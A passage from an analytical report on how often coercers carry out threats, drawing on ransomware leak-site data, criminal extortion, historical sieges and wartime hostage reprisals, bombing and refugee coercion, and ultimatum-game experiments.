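| Medium (51–250) | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| Small (up to 50) | 303 | 6 (2%) |
| All | 426 | 30 (7%) |

The figures do not separate companies that paid from those that refused. If a quarter paid, as in the overlapping Dutch dataset, and gangs listed none of those that did, then they listed 30 of about 320 refusers, or 9%. Many of these refusers faced no real threat of publication, because the attackers had copied nothing. If attackers stole data in only half of the cases, the rate among refusers whose data was stolen is about 19%. The same assumptions give 28% to 56% for large companies, but that range is based on only ten listings.

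The LockBit leak supports a similar rate. LockBit's site named 39 organisations during the months the leaked database covers, and 11 of them had negotiated in the leaked chats. Since 63 victims negotiated without paying, LockBit named at most about one in six of these in that period, though it may have named others later.

Both estimates could be too low. A gang may sell data privately, publish it where researchers don't look, or break up before publishing a particular victim's data. Both could also be too high as measures of harm, since a name on a leak site does not prove that the gang released anyone's private records. After police disrupted LockBit in 2024, the group filled its site partly with old posts and material from other gangs.

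Leak sites give a distorted picture of attacks overall. They named 19 large Dutch companies, while Meurs, Junger and colleagues estimated 138 attacks on such companies. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) found that 15 of 325 groups had made more than half of 27,629 posts. Gangs that make threats but never post anything don't appear in the data at all.

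Even on generous assumptions, ransomware gangs do not seem to carry out nearly all of their threats against victims who refuse to pay. They may do so less often than states, which are estimated to carry out a third or more of their threats when their demands are refused. So threats are not necessarily carried out often just because doing so takes little effort.

One reason is that the threat also takes little effort to make, since a gang can put the same claim of stolen data in every ransom note, whether or not it stole any. In four of six Dutch cases that Meurs and colleagues describe, the victim did not believe the claim, and no data appeared on the leak site. Two of those victims paid anyway because they needed their files. In another case, the gang supplied a list of what it had taken. The victim decided the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the gang published them.

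Their game-theoretic model, with values chosen to resemble real attacks, also implies that criminals will often falsely claim to have stolen data. This resembles the bluffing game described earlier, except that the target is unsure whether the attacker has anything to publish.

Gangs also choose which threats to carry out. Police officers told Meurs and colleagues that some gangs publish only the data of large organisations, to gain a reputation for attacking important victims. Gangs often threaten in their ransom notes to double the price after 48 hours, but experienced negotiators know that this rarely happens. The researcher Max Smeets says that LockBit's affiliates were usually more interested in the next victim than in the files of the last one.

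### What victims get for their money

Ransomware attackers usually provide the decryption key once a victim pays. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three (2.5%) received no key and eight (6.7%) received one that arrived late or did not fully work. The attackers asked at least nine (7.6%) for more money. In the most extreme case, a company paid about 10,000 euros and then faced a demand for some 1.3 million, supposedly because the price had been per server. The company refused and spent more than 2.5 million euros on recovery. The researchers may not have learned of every failure, so these rates are probably minimums.

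Concern for their reputation gives ransomware gangs a reason to provide decryption keys to victims who pay. One Dutch manufacturer that had paid received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the others without paying more after telling the attackers how much withholding them would hurt their reputation. Compass Security found that every paying victim in the LockBit chats got the decryption tool, though in two cases only after LockBit's managers intervened. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence*, which draws on the firm's own cases, concludes that small groups without an established name are much more likely to deceive victims or demand a second payment.

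Repeat demands appear more common in surveys than in the Dutch records. Mishcon de Reya's *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation* cites a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 37% of victims who paid faced a second demand. The survey is more recent than the Dutch records. It may also count demands from a different gang or over the stolen data, whereas none of the nine Dutch cases involved a repeat demand over data that the gang had failed to delete.

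Promises to delete data are much harder to check. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Coveware notes that many advisers had recommended paying because they assumed LockBit would protect its reputation. But a reputation protects victims only if they can find out when they have been cheated, and for years nobody could. According to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even the affiliates did not know the data had been kept, so some may have made the promise in good faith.

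Keeping stolen data is less harmful than publishing it, but it leaves third parties exposed to a later threat. Unlike a kidnapper, who gives up leverage by releasing a hostage, a data thief can keep a copy, and so can anyone the thief has shared it with. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company. After someone reportedly paid for the records to be deleted, a separate gang turned out to have kept samples and the names of the affected companies. Those companies would have remained exposed even if Icarus had deleted everything it held.

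Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* quotes Smeets, who examined the data police seized from LockBit, as saying that organisations that paid were more likely to appear in the press than those that refused. This initial comparison covered 100 of each. Payment may not have caused the publicity, because organisations may pay when an attack has badly disrupted them, and journalists are more likely to notice such attacks.

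Exposing LockBit's lies may have made victims less willing to pay it. Gray and colleagues report that its "compromise-to-payment" rate fell from 54% before the police operation to 11.5% afterwards, but the two figures do not seem comparable. According to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, by Britain's National Crime Agency, 148 affiliates had built attacks and at most 80 of them had ever received a ransom. That is 54% of the affiliates, whereas the 11.5% is a share of victims. LockBit clearly earned much less after the operation, but these figures do not measure how much victims' trust had changed.

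### Vastaamo, Medibank and Kido

The Vastaamo extortionist began publishing therapy notes soon after the company refused to pay, and then apparently released most of the files by mistake. The hackers who threatened Medibank, an Australian health insurer, acted more deliberately. They had taken data on 9.7 million current and former customers. In November 2022 Medibank announced that it would not pay, saying experts had advised that paying was unlikely to prevent publication.

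Within two days of Medibank's refusal to pay, the hackers began posting records on the dark web, singling out people who had made claims for abortions or addiction treatment. They said they had asked for 10 million US dollars and then offered to settle for 9.7 million, a dollar per customer. On 1 December they posted what appeared to be the rest of the data and declared the case closed. Medibank had already made its refusal clear, so the final release was very unlikely to be meant to change its mind. The hackers may have wanted to frighten later targets, or they may have acted out of spite.

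In September 2025 a new group calling itself Radiant stole records on about 8,000 children from Kido, a nursery chain with sites in London, and demanded a ransom. It posted the names, photographs and addresses of ten children, then ten more, and phoned some of their parents. After widespread outrage, Radiant blurred the photographs, then removed the profiles, and told the BBC that it was sorry and had deleted everything. Police arrested two 17-year-olds a few days later.

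Radiant had already carried out part of its threat, and nobody outside the group could confirm the deletion. But it did stop, even though continuing would have taken almost no effort. Gangs normally publish data to protect their reputations, but the BBC reported that other criminals had warned Radiant that attacking children would damage its own. The outcry also made a serious police investigation more likely, so publishing more would have been much riskier for the group than the small effort of uploading a file suggests.

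Relying on this kind of restraint would be unwise. The patients of Vastaamo and Medibank also attracted great public sympathy, but their extortionists continued. Radiant's inexperience may also have made it unusually sensitive to pressure. Victims the public does not sympathise with would have even less protection.

### Protection rackets

Gangs that extort shopkeepers face the familiar problem of making their threats credible, since burning down a shop brings in no money. In *Credible Threats in Extortion* (1997), the economists Konrad and Skaperdas studied how gangs can solve this problem.

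A larger gang can have more reason to carry out its threats, as a hypothetical example shows. A gang collects 100 dollars a month from each of 20 shops, and burning one down costs it 1,000 dollars in effort and risk. If it ignores one refusal and the other 19 owners then stop paying, it loses 1,900 dollars in the first month alone, so it has good reason to burn the shop. A gang with only two shops would stand to lose just 100 dollars a month from the other shop, so it would need ten months to recover the cost of burning one. If it expected the police or a rival to drive it out before then, it would do better to ignore the refusal.

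Established gangs with many payers should therefore punish refusal reliably but rarely need to. Violence should be more common where a gang is new or another gang disputes its territory, because shopkeepers do not yet know whom to fear. If so, visible violence is a poor guide to the amount of extortion.

Records from El Salvador fit this account. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero, Schmidt-Padilla and colleagues, 2021) examined payments that a large distributor made to gangs to let its deliveries through. After the gangs agreed in 2016 not to fight each other, violence fell sharply, but extortion payments rose by 15% to 20% in areas where they had competed. Pharmacies raised their prices, and more people with chronic illnesses went to hospital. Nobody had threatened these patients, but they suffered because the target paid.

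A ransomware gang's leak site, like the burnt-out shop of someone who refused to pay extortionists, shows other targets that threats are carried out. The gang doesn't have to punish everyone who refuses, as long as other targets see the punishments it does carry out. Listing a few well-known companies may frighten later victims as much as listing hundreds of small firms would, which would help to explain why large Dutch companies were so much more likely than small ones to end up on a leak site. Gangs can also drop threats against obscure companies more safely, because ransomware victims, unlike neighbouring shopkeepers, usually cannot see who refused and went unpunished.

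### Banning ransom payments

Some governments have banned ransom payments by public bodies, but these bans leave most private companies free to pay. North Carolina bars its state and local public bodies from paying a ransom or even negotiating, and Florida banned payments by state agencies and local governments in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

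A ban on paying ransoms, like Italy's freeze on the assets of kidnap victims' families, can discourage only attackers who know about it and choose their victims. Ransomware gangs can choose more easily than kidnappers who seize whichever foreigner they meet, because they can usually identify an organisation before they encrypt its files. But they may not know the law or may doubt that a hospital will obey it in an emergency, and they can sell the data even if the victim doesn't pay.

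Counting attacks before and after a ban on ransom payments would not reliably show whether the ban worked. Two American states account for a small part of a worldwide business, and payment rates have been falling among organisations that no ban covers. An organisation that pays illegally has a reason to hide the attack, as Italian families did.

A ban on ransom payments would most immediately harm organisations that cannot recover without a key, and the people who depend on them. Baltimore was under no such ban when it refused a demand for about 76,000 dollars in 2019. The city estimated its losses at around 18 million dollars, and residents could not use some city services for weeks. Meurs and colleagues oppose a complete ban because it could ruin unprepared victims, and because criminals who cannot collect ransoms may find other ways to profit from private data.

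They prefer a tax on ransoms or a legal cap. With a cap, a negotiator could truthfully say that the law forbids a higher payment, much as the house buyer in Schelling's example could point to the bet. This would reduce what gangs earn from the largest victims while still allowing unprepared victims to pay. But a gang might treat the cap as the standard price, and small organisations whose ransoms are already below it would gain no bargaining power. Working backups have fewer drawbacks. In the Dutch data, victims who could restore everything were much less likely to pay.

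For the people named in stolen files, the effect of a ban on ransom payments depends on how many attacks it prevents. About a quarter of Dutch victims paid. If payment always prevented publication, a complete ban would have to deter more than about a quarter of attacks to reduce the number of leaks. If gangs leak some payers' data anyway, the ban could reduce leaks by deterring a smaller share of attacks.

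Police can also act against the gangs directly. Meurs and colleagues studied what happened to 17 gangs with working leak sites after arrests, sanctions, server seizures and similar measures. Seven shut down, two reappeared under new names and eight carried on, typically with fewer victims. Some of the seven might have closed anyway, since the average strain of ransomware lasted only 70 days in 2022.

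## Historical cases of mass harm to civilians as coercion

Kidnappers and online extortionists seldom kill more than a few people, but armies and governments have threatened whole towns, and sometimes whole peoples, to make someone else surrender, stop fighting or pay. For the same purpose, they have sacked besieged towns, shot hostages in occupied countries, bombed cities and driven refugees across borders.

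### Sieges

European custom gave a besieged town several chances to surrender. As Gavin Daly explains in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, the attacking commander first invited the governor to discuss terms, and the governor nearly always declined. The attackers then dug trenches towards the walls and brought up their guns. Once the guns had made a gap wide enough for an assault, the defenders had a last chance to surrender. If they forced the attackers to storm the gap, custom allowed the victors to kill the garrison and sack the town, which meant robbery and often rape and murder. People who justified the custom called it revenge for the attackers' losses, a reward for the soldiers and a warning to the next town.

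Armies threatened civilians in besieged towns long before they had guns. Brosset (2025) collected 730 sieges from 51 narratives for a thesis, *Siege Warfare in Medieval Syria and the Jazīra (1097-1192)*. The typical siege lasted no more than 45 days and ended in an assault or a surrender. Brosset told The Jordan Times that most inhabitants probably knew an assault meant death or enslavement. But the treatment of civilians varied enormously with time, place and circumstances, according to *The ingenuity of torture and war*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on medieval atrocities.

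The Mongols are the most notorious besiegers, and their victims are the hardest to count. According to the encyclopedia article *Mongol invasion of Khorasan*, modern historians think chroniclers exaggerated the deaths in the 1221 campaign of Tolui, a son of Genghis Khan. Merv, Nishapur and Herat could have supported only a fraction of their reported populations, and people seemed to return in implausible numbers to cities the Mongols had destroyed. Merv rebelled again that same year, and the Mongols reportedly killed another 100,000 people there. The military history site Weapons and Warfare counters that archaeology supports the accounts of destruction, since Balkh, Otrar and Nishapur never recovered. But a ruined site is poor evidence of how many people died or whether they had refused terms. The people of Nishapur asked for terms when Tolui arrived, but the Mongols refused because the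 city's defenders had earlier killed Genghis Khan's son-in-law.

Armies often sacked towns in Europe's wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The worst sack, at Magdeburg in Germany in 1631, killed an estimated 20,000 people. Surrender did not always protect the defenders. When the Dutch town of Haarlem surrendered in 1573, the Duke of Alba executed its garrison despite earlier assurances.

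The practice then became rare in Western Europe. During the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), the Duke of Marlborough conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries without storming or sacking any town. This is weak evidence of mercy, because all 26 surrendered, leaving no refusals from which to calculate a follow-through rate. Better artillery had made it nearly hopeless to defend a breach in the walls, and a governor could now surrender at that point without dishonour. In Spain, a few garrisons in the same war did hold out. The attackers plundered their towns and killed some civilians, but they carried out a wholesale sack only at Xativa, so follow-through had probably become milder as well.

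Armies sacked towns in Spain again a century later, in the Peninsular War of 1808–14. Of about 30 sieges, six ended in a sack, three by the French and three by the British. In all six, the garrison had refused to surrender after the attackers breached the walls. Most of the other sieges ended in negotiated surrender. So a sack usually followed when a garrison refused to surrender and the attackers broke in. At Burgos, the British gave up the siege without breaking in.

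In the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), Daly writes that the French garrisons of the three towns the British sacked were obeying Napoleon's order not to surrender. British soldiers spared these garrisons and attacked the Spanish inhabitants, whom they had come to liberate. A governor who surrendered too early could also face execution by his own side, as the commander of Glatz did under Frederick the Great in 1760. The custom of sack committed the attackers to punishing resistance, and Napoleon's order committed the defenders to resisting. Game theorists warn about this kind of conflict between commitments, but here most of the harm fell on people who had made neither commitment.

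At Lerida, the French general Suchet used civilians more directly. He drove the inhabitants into the citadel along with the last of the garrison, then bombarded it to force the garrison to surrender, which it did.

### Hostage shootings in Serbia

In September 1941, during an uprising in occupied Serbia, the German High Command told its officers to regard the execution of 50 to 100 communists as appropriate retaliation for the death of one German soldier. The order also rejected starting with mild punishments and threatening worse, according to the prosecution's opening statement in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project. General Franz Böhme, the new commander in Serbia, set the numbers at 100 people for each soldier killed and 50 for each one wounded. A second order told commanders to hold hostages at all times and publish their names. The threat was meant to deter attacks, so each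 attack on German troops counts as a refusal to comply.

*Anti-partisan warfare and reprisals in WWII Yugoslavia* (Thompson, 2004), an online collection of trial documents, reproduces one division's reports. The division lost 32 dead and 127 wounded between 21 September and 15 November 1941.

| 342nd Infantry Division | People |
|---|---|
| Killings the rule required | 9,550 |
| Hostages shot | 2,685 |
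| Insurgents killed in combat, which the division also counted | 905 |
| Killings still "due" | 5,960 |

The division therefore shot 28% of the hostages the rule required. At the end of October it asked for instructions because it had no prisoners left to shoot. It later explained that it had sent its hostages to concentration camps, where others could still kill them, so the shortfall had little to do with mercy.

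The number killed is also uncertain in the best-known case in the trial. After partisans killed about 21 soldiers near Topola, Böhme ordered the shooting of 2,100 prisoners. In their judgment, included in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*, the judges found only 449 of these deaths conclusively proved, although they saw signs of many more. German units therefore carried out somewhere between a fifth and all of the killings Böhme ordered. A yes-or-no count would record the threat as carried out in either case.

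At Kragujevac, German troops and local collaborators killed nearly 3,000 people although nobody had attacked Germans in the city. According to a German report quoted in WW2 Days' *NAZIS KILL 3,000 SERBIAN CIVILIANS IN REPRISAL*, the army killed people there because it could not find enough hostages elsewhere. By April 1942 the regional commander had reported 21,809 people killed in retaliation since the previous September. According to the German broadcaster DW, such "atonement" killings claimed at least 80,000 lives.

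It is hard to tell whether the killings reduced attacks. In four successive ten-day reports from February and March 1942, the Germans counted 45, 43, 36 and 49 acts of sabotage and attacks. The last report described Serbia as generally calm, even though it listed the most incidents. German deaths fell from 25 in the first report to one in the last. Deterrence could explain that drop, but so could military defeat, since German forces and their allies claimed to have killed more than 2,800 enemies in the first two reporting periods.

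### Reprisals in Belarus and Italy

*External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence* (Zhukov, 2017) compares reprisals across 192 districts of Belarus, where German forces destroyed more than 8,500 villages. According to the paper, the army's rule after an attack on its troops was to burn every village within four kilometres. The Germans responded quite differently when Soviet partisans blew up railway lines.

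| What partisans did in a district that month | Civilians killed there, month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26 | 31 |
| Sabotaged railways only | 65 | 43 |
| Destroyed German garrisons only | 97 | 261 |
| Both | 109 | 297 |

The figures are averages per district. Zhukov's explanation is that the Germans needed local people to repair the track, and that troops guarding railways could not raid villages. Killings may also have fallen after sabotage because they had been unusually high the month before. Zhukov reports that the difference holds up in many statistical tests. But killings did not visibly fall after sabotage in districts where partisans also attacked garrisons.

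The Germans carried out their threat to kill villagers thousands of times, but this did not stop the partisans, who eventually had more than 120,000 fighters and controlled over half the territory. Soviet planners in Moscow gave little weight to the safety of Belarusian civilians, and many historians think partisans provoked reprisals on purpose. The threat had little effect on people who did not much mind losing the villagers, just as Bob would not pay to protect a stranger's savings.

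In Italy, the Germans customarily killed ten prisoners for each victim of an attack, according to NS-Täter in Italien's *Repression from Two Sides*. Bertazzini and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Economics of Civilian Victimization*, assembled records of about 5,300 episodes between 1943 and 1945 in which German and allied Fascist troops killed some 25,000 people. These records are a good measure of harm but a poor measure of threats, because many of the episodes were not reprisals and the records leave out every partisan attack that the Germans did not retaliate for.

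### Bombing cities

Between the world wars, British aircraft bombed rebellious communities in Iraq, Afghanistan and Africa to make them submit. According to a review in the New Statesman (2017), the historian Thomas Hippler sees this colonial "air policing" as the model for later campaigns against cities. The review adds that bombing of this kind has not delivered the political results its advocates promised.

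Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, examined every attempt they could identify to coerce a country from the air between 1917 and 1999. Of the 53 attempts, 19 succeeded (36%), according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). That is slightly below the success rate of military threats between states in general. Horowitz and Reiter found that attackers did better when they exploited the target's military weaknesses, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Robert Pape had reached a similar conclusion in *Bombing to Win* (1996), arguing that bombing coerces a government when it convinces the government that its armed forces cannot win. He argued that killing civilians rarely works, because governments at war will accept terrible losses among their own people before giving up something they regard as vital.

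Some of the 34 failures consisted only of a threat, and in others the attacker was already bombing and offered to stop, so they are not 34 cases of an attacker carrying out a refused threat. A bombing campaign is mostly a threat to keep bombing, and because the attacker carries it out day by day, the target has little reason to doubt it. The target doubts whether more bombing will be worse than conceding, and a population that has already lived through months of it may have less left to lose.

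### Driving out refugees

A government can also threaten to send large numbers of people across a border. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill found at least 56 such attempts between 1951 and 2006. Nearly three-quarters achieved at least part of their aim, according to Tufts Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026). That is about twice the success rate of bombing, though Greenhill's count includes partial successes.

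Tufts Hemispheres describes two ways the pressure works. The coercer may try to overwhelm the target's capacity to take in refugees, or it may exploit political divisions and moral commitments that make it hard for the target either to accept them or to turn them away. In the first case, the target may give in because it doesn't want the refugees, even if it doesn't care what happens to them, and the deal it makes may do nothing for them.

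In 1980 Fidel Castro let tens of thousands of Cubans leave for Florida by boat. Tufts Journal (2008) reports that he used the crisis to obtain an American agreement on prosecuting hijackers and eventually a new immigration accord. Vietnam won economic aid in the 1990s by threatening an exodus, according to Working Immigrants' *Threatened population expulsions as a strategy of conflct* (2021), a blog post on Greenhill's research. The post also reports that Bangladesh deterred Burma from expelling Muslims.

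Greenhill's success rate combines cases like Vietnam's, where the coercer mainly threatened, with cases like Cuba's, where people had already left. We therefore can't use it to work out the share of attempts in which people were displaced, or how often coercers carried out their threats. About 15 of the 56 attempts failed completely. Even if all 15 ended in mass expulsion, counting only those would miss successful attempts that also displaced people, such as Castro's in Cuba. The 56 attempts involved more than 40 displaced groups, which suggests that actual displacement was common.

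### Why commanders followed through

By 1943, German officers in Serbia had a table from the command in Belgrade that set how many people to kill for each kind of incident, including damage to property. When someone cut a telephone line, for example, the local command proposed a reprisal, headquarters approved or changed it, and the local command carried it out. An officer who followed the table didn't have to ask whether the killing would deter anyone. In the occupied Soviet Union, by contrast, the army let any commissioned officer order reprisals.

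Delegation could limit the killing or increase it. Some German soldiers in Serbia were less willing to kill than their generals. The first 449 shootings for Topola affected the men so much that their commanders gave the job to another unit, and in February 1942 the regional commander was still complaining that his troops were too lenient. When a town was stormed, by contrast, the soldiers themselves wanted to plunder, and many officers thought they could not stop them. A besieging general could credibly threaten a sack because he might not be able to prevent one.

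Killing hostages also took fewer resources than sending more troops. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, repeatedly asked for reinforcements, and the High Command responded by demanding harsher measures. The tribunal concluded that the High Command wanted to use terror as a substitute for soldiers. List's requests are good evidence of this because he made them during the war, whereas most of the defendants' other explanations come from the trial.

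Because German commanders held the victims in contempt, they saw even less reason to hold back. In its order of September 1941, the High Command claimed that human life counted for almost nothing in the countries concerned. In reprisal for the attack at Topola, the army shot Jews and Roma taken from camps, who had no connection with the place or the attack. It is hard to see how shooting them would deter Serbian partisans, and the judges thought that fixed reprisal ratios served revenge more than deterrence. The Nazis were also murdering Jews and Roma wherever they ruled, so many of these prisoners would probably have died even without an attack. Their deaths can therefore be only partly attributed to the army carrying out a threat.

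Commanders often said they wanted to intimidate the next target. The Duke of Berwick razed Xativa in 1707 "to impress terror" and prevent similar resistance elsewhere. Böhme told his troops to create an intimidating example for all of Serbia. Yet a lieutenant who shot Jews and Roma near Belgrade in October 1941 closed the road and sent the civilian drivers away to keep the killings secret. Concern for reputation may explain the public shootings, but it can't explain these killings, because few people would know about them.

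### How famous cases distort the record

People remember sacked cities such as Magdeburg better than towns that surrendered. Three of the British army's four big sieges in Spain in 1812–13 ended in a sack, compared with only about one in five of all sieges in the Peninsular War. Someone who knew only the famous British sieges would think sacks were almost four times as common as they were.

Fame also leads people to exaggerate death tolls. One British memoirist wrote that no city except Jerusalem had suffered a worse fate than Badajoz, yet Daly puts the number of civilians killed there at around 125. Which massacres become famous can also be arbitrary. The Kragujevac massacre is better known than the one at Kraljevo, although they happened in the same month and killed similar numbers of people, according to the encyclopedia article *Kraljevo massacre*.

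This process leaves out small cases. Of the 5,300 episodes in Italy, only 18 killed more than 100 people, and 47% killed just one. A history based on those 18 would greatly overstate the death toll of a typical episode and omit most of the occasions when soldiers killed civilians. Successful threats are also missing, because a town that surrendered after hearing what happened to its neighbour left no massacre to record.

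### What held commanders back

Fear for captured Germans restrained some German officers, but not those in charge. According to an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), a battalion that Böhme had sent to punish the town of Gornji Milanovac first tried to exchange its hostages. Böhme was furious and sent it back to carry out the order, and the soldiers razed the town. After Kragujevac and Kraljevo, the guerrillas began to shoot captured Germans. The reprisals continued under Böhme's successors, and the tribunal found that each side's atrocities had provoked more from the other. Retaliation in kind seems to be a weak restraint when it falls on ordinary soldiers and the people giving the orders are far away.

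Reciprocity may have worked better in sieges. Daly describes siege customs as resting on it, and an officer who besieged a town one year might have to defend one the next. But sacks became rarer as guns improved, states paid their soldiers more regularly and educated officers came to value humanity in war, and historians cannot separate these causes. Enlightenment writers on war also meant their rules of restraint only for enemies they considered civilised. Russian troops may have killed 25,000 people when they sacked the Ottoman fortress of Ishmail in 1790.

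There is better evidence that perpetrators held back when their victims were useful to them alive. In August 1942, after partisans destroyed a railway junction at Slavnoe in Belarus, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge received orders to burn all the villages along 137 kilometres of track. General Johann-Georg Richert objected that the army needed the villagers to clear the line and the houses to quarter its troops. Kluge persuaded his superiors to drop the plan, though the army still shot 100 people. This account comes from Richert's testimony at a war crimes trial, where he had strong reason to exaggerate his moderation, but it fits the pattern in Zhukov's figures.

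There is little sign that fear of prosecution saved anyone in Serbia. Böhme told the recipients of one of his harshest orders to destroy it after passing it on, which suggests that he worried about exposure, but the killing went ahead. The law also gave commanders less to fear than one might expect. Even in 1948, the judges in the Hostage Case held that an occupying army could lawfully shoot hostages as a last resort, and they condemned the German reprisals for being excessive and arbitrary. They sentenced List and one other general to life in prison and six more to between seven and 20 years, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Military Wiki's *Hostages Trial* reports that at least three of the six were free by 1951. Later commanders may have taken these trials seriously, but only evidence from later wars could show that. The bans on sacking towns are no better as evidence that the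 law restrained commanders, because the United States adopted its ban in 1863 and other countries agreed to one in 1899, long after sacks had become rare in Western Europe.

The strongest evidence concerns discipline inside the coercer's army. The German command in Italy approved of some killings but generally opposed indiscriminate ones, which could turn the population against it. Bertazzini and Giorcelli studied what happened when fighting began on a new front line and commanders could no longer keep track of their men. The chance that soldiers would kill two or more civilians in a given municipality rose from about 0.1% to 1% that day, then fell back after about three days. The increase was greatest far from divisional headquarters. It was no larger where partisans or Allied bombers had made the soldiers less safe, so fear is an unlikely explanation. Single killings, which the command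 was more willing to accept, did not increase.

This kind of restraint depends on what the commanders want. In Serbia, Böhme threatened to court-martial soldiers who showed mercy.

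## Experiments with people

Records of real threats make it hard to separate one cause from another. A government that sends troops may also care more about the dispute than one that doesn't, and a kidnapper who kills an unransomed hostage may never have wanted a ransom. Experimenters can put people in the same situation, change one feature at random and compare what they do, but the harms they use have to be small or imaginary.

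### The trucking game

Around 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested what happens when two people with a shared problem gain the power to threaten each other. According to the textbook chapter *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), pairs of women played the owners of two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each player started with 4 dollars and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The quickest route was a one-lane road that the trucks entered from opposite ends, so when they met, one had to back up. Each player also had her own long road, but lost 10 cents every time she took it.

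Some pairs had no means of threatening each other. In other pairs, Acme had a gate that could block the one-lane road, and in the rest both players had one. The players without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players earned less, though Acme did better than Bolt. Pairs did worst when both players had gates, because they wasted time in standoffs on the road. Many pairs did improve with practice.

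Bolt therefore earned more when she was defenceless than when she could retaliate, which suggests that being able to make threats may not make a target safer. But players could also use the gate to seize the road, and some of the losses came from this. Acme could close the gate, make Bolt reverse, then open it and drive through. The stakes were also low. *The Bamberg Trucking Game*, an article on a modern version, describes the money in the original as fictitious.

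*The Face of Bargaining*, a journal article on a two-person game with the same three conditions, reports that players who were allowed to talk did no better than players who were not. When the experimenters forced players to talk, they did better only if one player could make threats and the other could not. The article relates these results to the players' need to save face.

### Rejecting a bad offer

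The ultimatum game comes closer to testing whether people carry out threats. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, a study of how stakes affect such games, responders reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time, even though a purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount.

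A responder who rejects 10 dollars out of 100 gives up 10 dollars to take 90 from the proposer, a ratio of nine to one. At an offer of 20 dollars, the ratio is four to one. In the threat game described earlier, the threatener loses 2 by following through and the target loses 10, so the ratio is five to one, between those two. Many people will therefore accept a loss at about that ratio to hurt a stranger they will never deal with again, although the simple theory implies that nobody should.

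The responder has done nothing wrong and is reacting to a stingy offer, whereas an extortionist started the dispute and may not feel wronged by a refusal. We therefore can't conclude that half of all threateners would follow through on a one-off threat. The responder may have more in common with the target, because many targets may also turn down a demand they regard as unfair even when conceding would leave them better off.

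Most early experiments used university students. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game with adults from 15 populations, including herders in Kenya, fishers in Colombia, and wage workers and farmers in Missouri.

This game and a second one had 1,762 players in total, and each pair played for a day's local wage. Responders had to decide which offers they would reject before hearing the actual offer.

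Overall, 56.5% rejected an offer of 10%. That share was below 15% in five of the societies and above 60% in four. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of this variation. A selfish proposer would have earned the most by offering 10% in eight populations and by offering an even split in two. Someone who used follow-through in one society to predict it in another could therefore be badly wrong, much as with Myerson's two islands.

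Anger at getting too little cannot explain every rejection. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people rejected offers of more than half, and in two of those, about half or more of the people rejected even the entire sum.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith propose in *Promises and Punishment* (2025) that people get angry, and will pay to punish someone, when they end up with less than they expected. If that holds for extortion, threateners who were sure the target would pay are the most likely to take revenge. A target that hints it will pay and then refuses may therefore be in more danger than one that refuses at once.

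### Higher stakes

People who reject 10 cents to make a point may still accept 1,000 dollars. For years, experimenters who raised the stakes found that rejections persisted. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums than earlier studies and a design that produced many low offers, and found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, a study in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times a participant's monthly spending, also found that responders accepted a given percentage more readily when the stakes were higher.

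In *Money talks*, a smaller brain-imaging study, participants also rejected unfair offers less often when the stakes were high (38%) than when they were low (56%). They rejected 34% of all offers from people but only 18% of those from computers, so they seem to have been partly punishing a person's choice.

These results suggest that revenge becomes rare when it is expensive. But in the ultimatum game, raising the stakes increases the responder's loss from rejecting an offer along with the proposer's, and real threateners can often do more harm without losing more themselves. The hackers who published Medibank's records did enormous harm and lost almost nothing by it. The high-stakes experiments are reassuring about threateners who must give up a large sum to follow through, but they provide little evidence about those who only have to upload a file.

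### Spite without a grievance

A responder who rejects an offer punishes someone who has treated them badly. Henrich and colleagues ran a second game, with three players, to see whether people will also pay to punish someone who has treated another person badly. The first player decided how to divide a sum of money with the second, who had no say. The third player had separate money worth half the sum and could pay to punish the first. If the sum was 100 dollars, the third player could spend 10 of their 50 dollars to take 30 from the first.

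About two-thirds of the third players paid to punish someone who had kept everything. The share ranged from around 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. The punishers gained nothing, so the punishment fits this report's definition of spite, though most people would call it justice. The same impulse might protect third parties if onlookers are willing to accept a loss to punish extortionists.

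In a harsher test, published in 2001, the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players pay to "burn" each other's winnings. Most players destroyed at least some of another player's money. They burned more from richer players, so envy or a sense of unfairness probably explains part of the result. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a threatener with nothing left to gain will not carry out the threat.

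### Harm that hardens the target

Hurting someone to show that a threat is serious may make the target less willing to concede. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested this in February 2016 with 1,761 Americans recruited online. All read about a tense dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, and each of the other four also read about a different incident.

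| Incident in the scenario | Would use force to back US claims | Would accept some economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% |
| China shoots down a US plane and the pilot dies | 64% | 66% |
| Chinese and US planes nearly collide | 46% | 58% |
| The planes collide and the US pilot dies | 58% | 66% |

The attack also made respondents more willing to accept military deaths and a risk of war. Its effect was about six to ten times as large as the effect of telling them that the United States had the stronger forces in the region.

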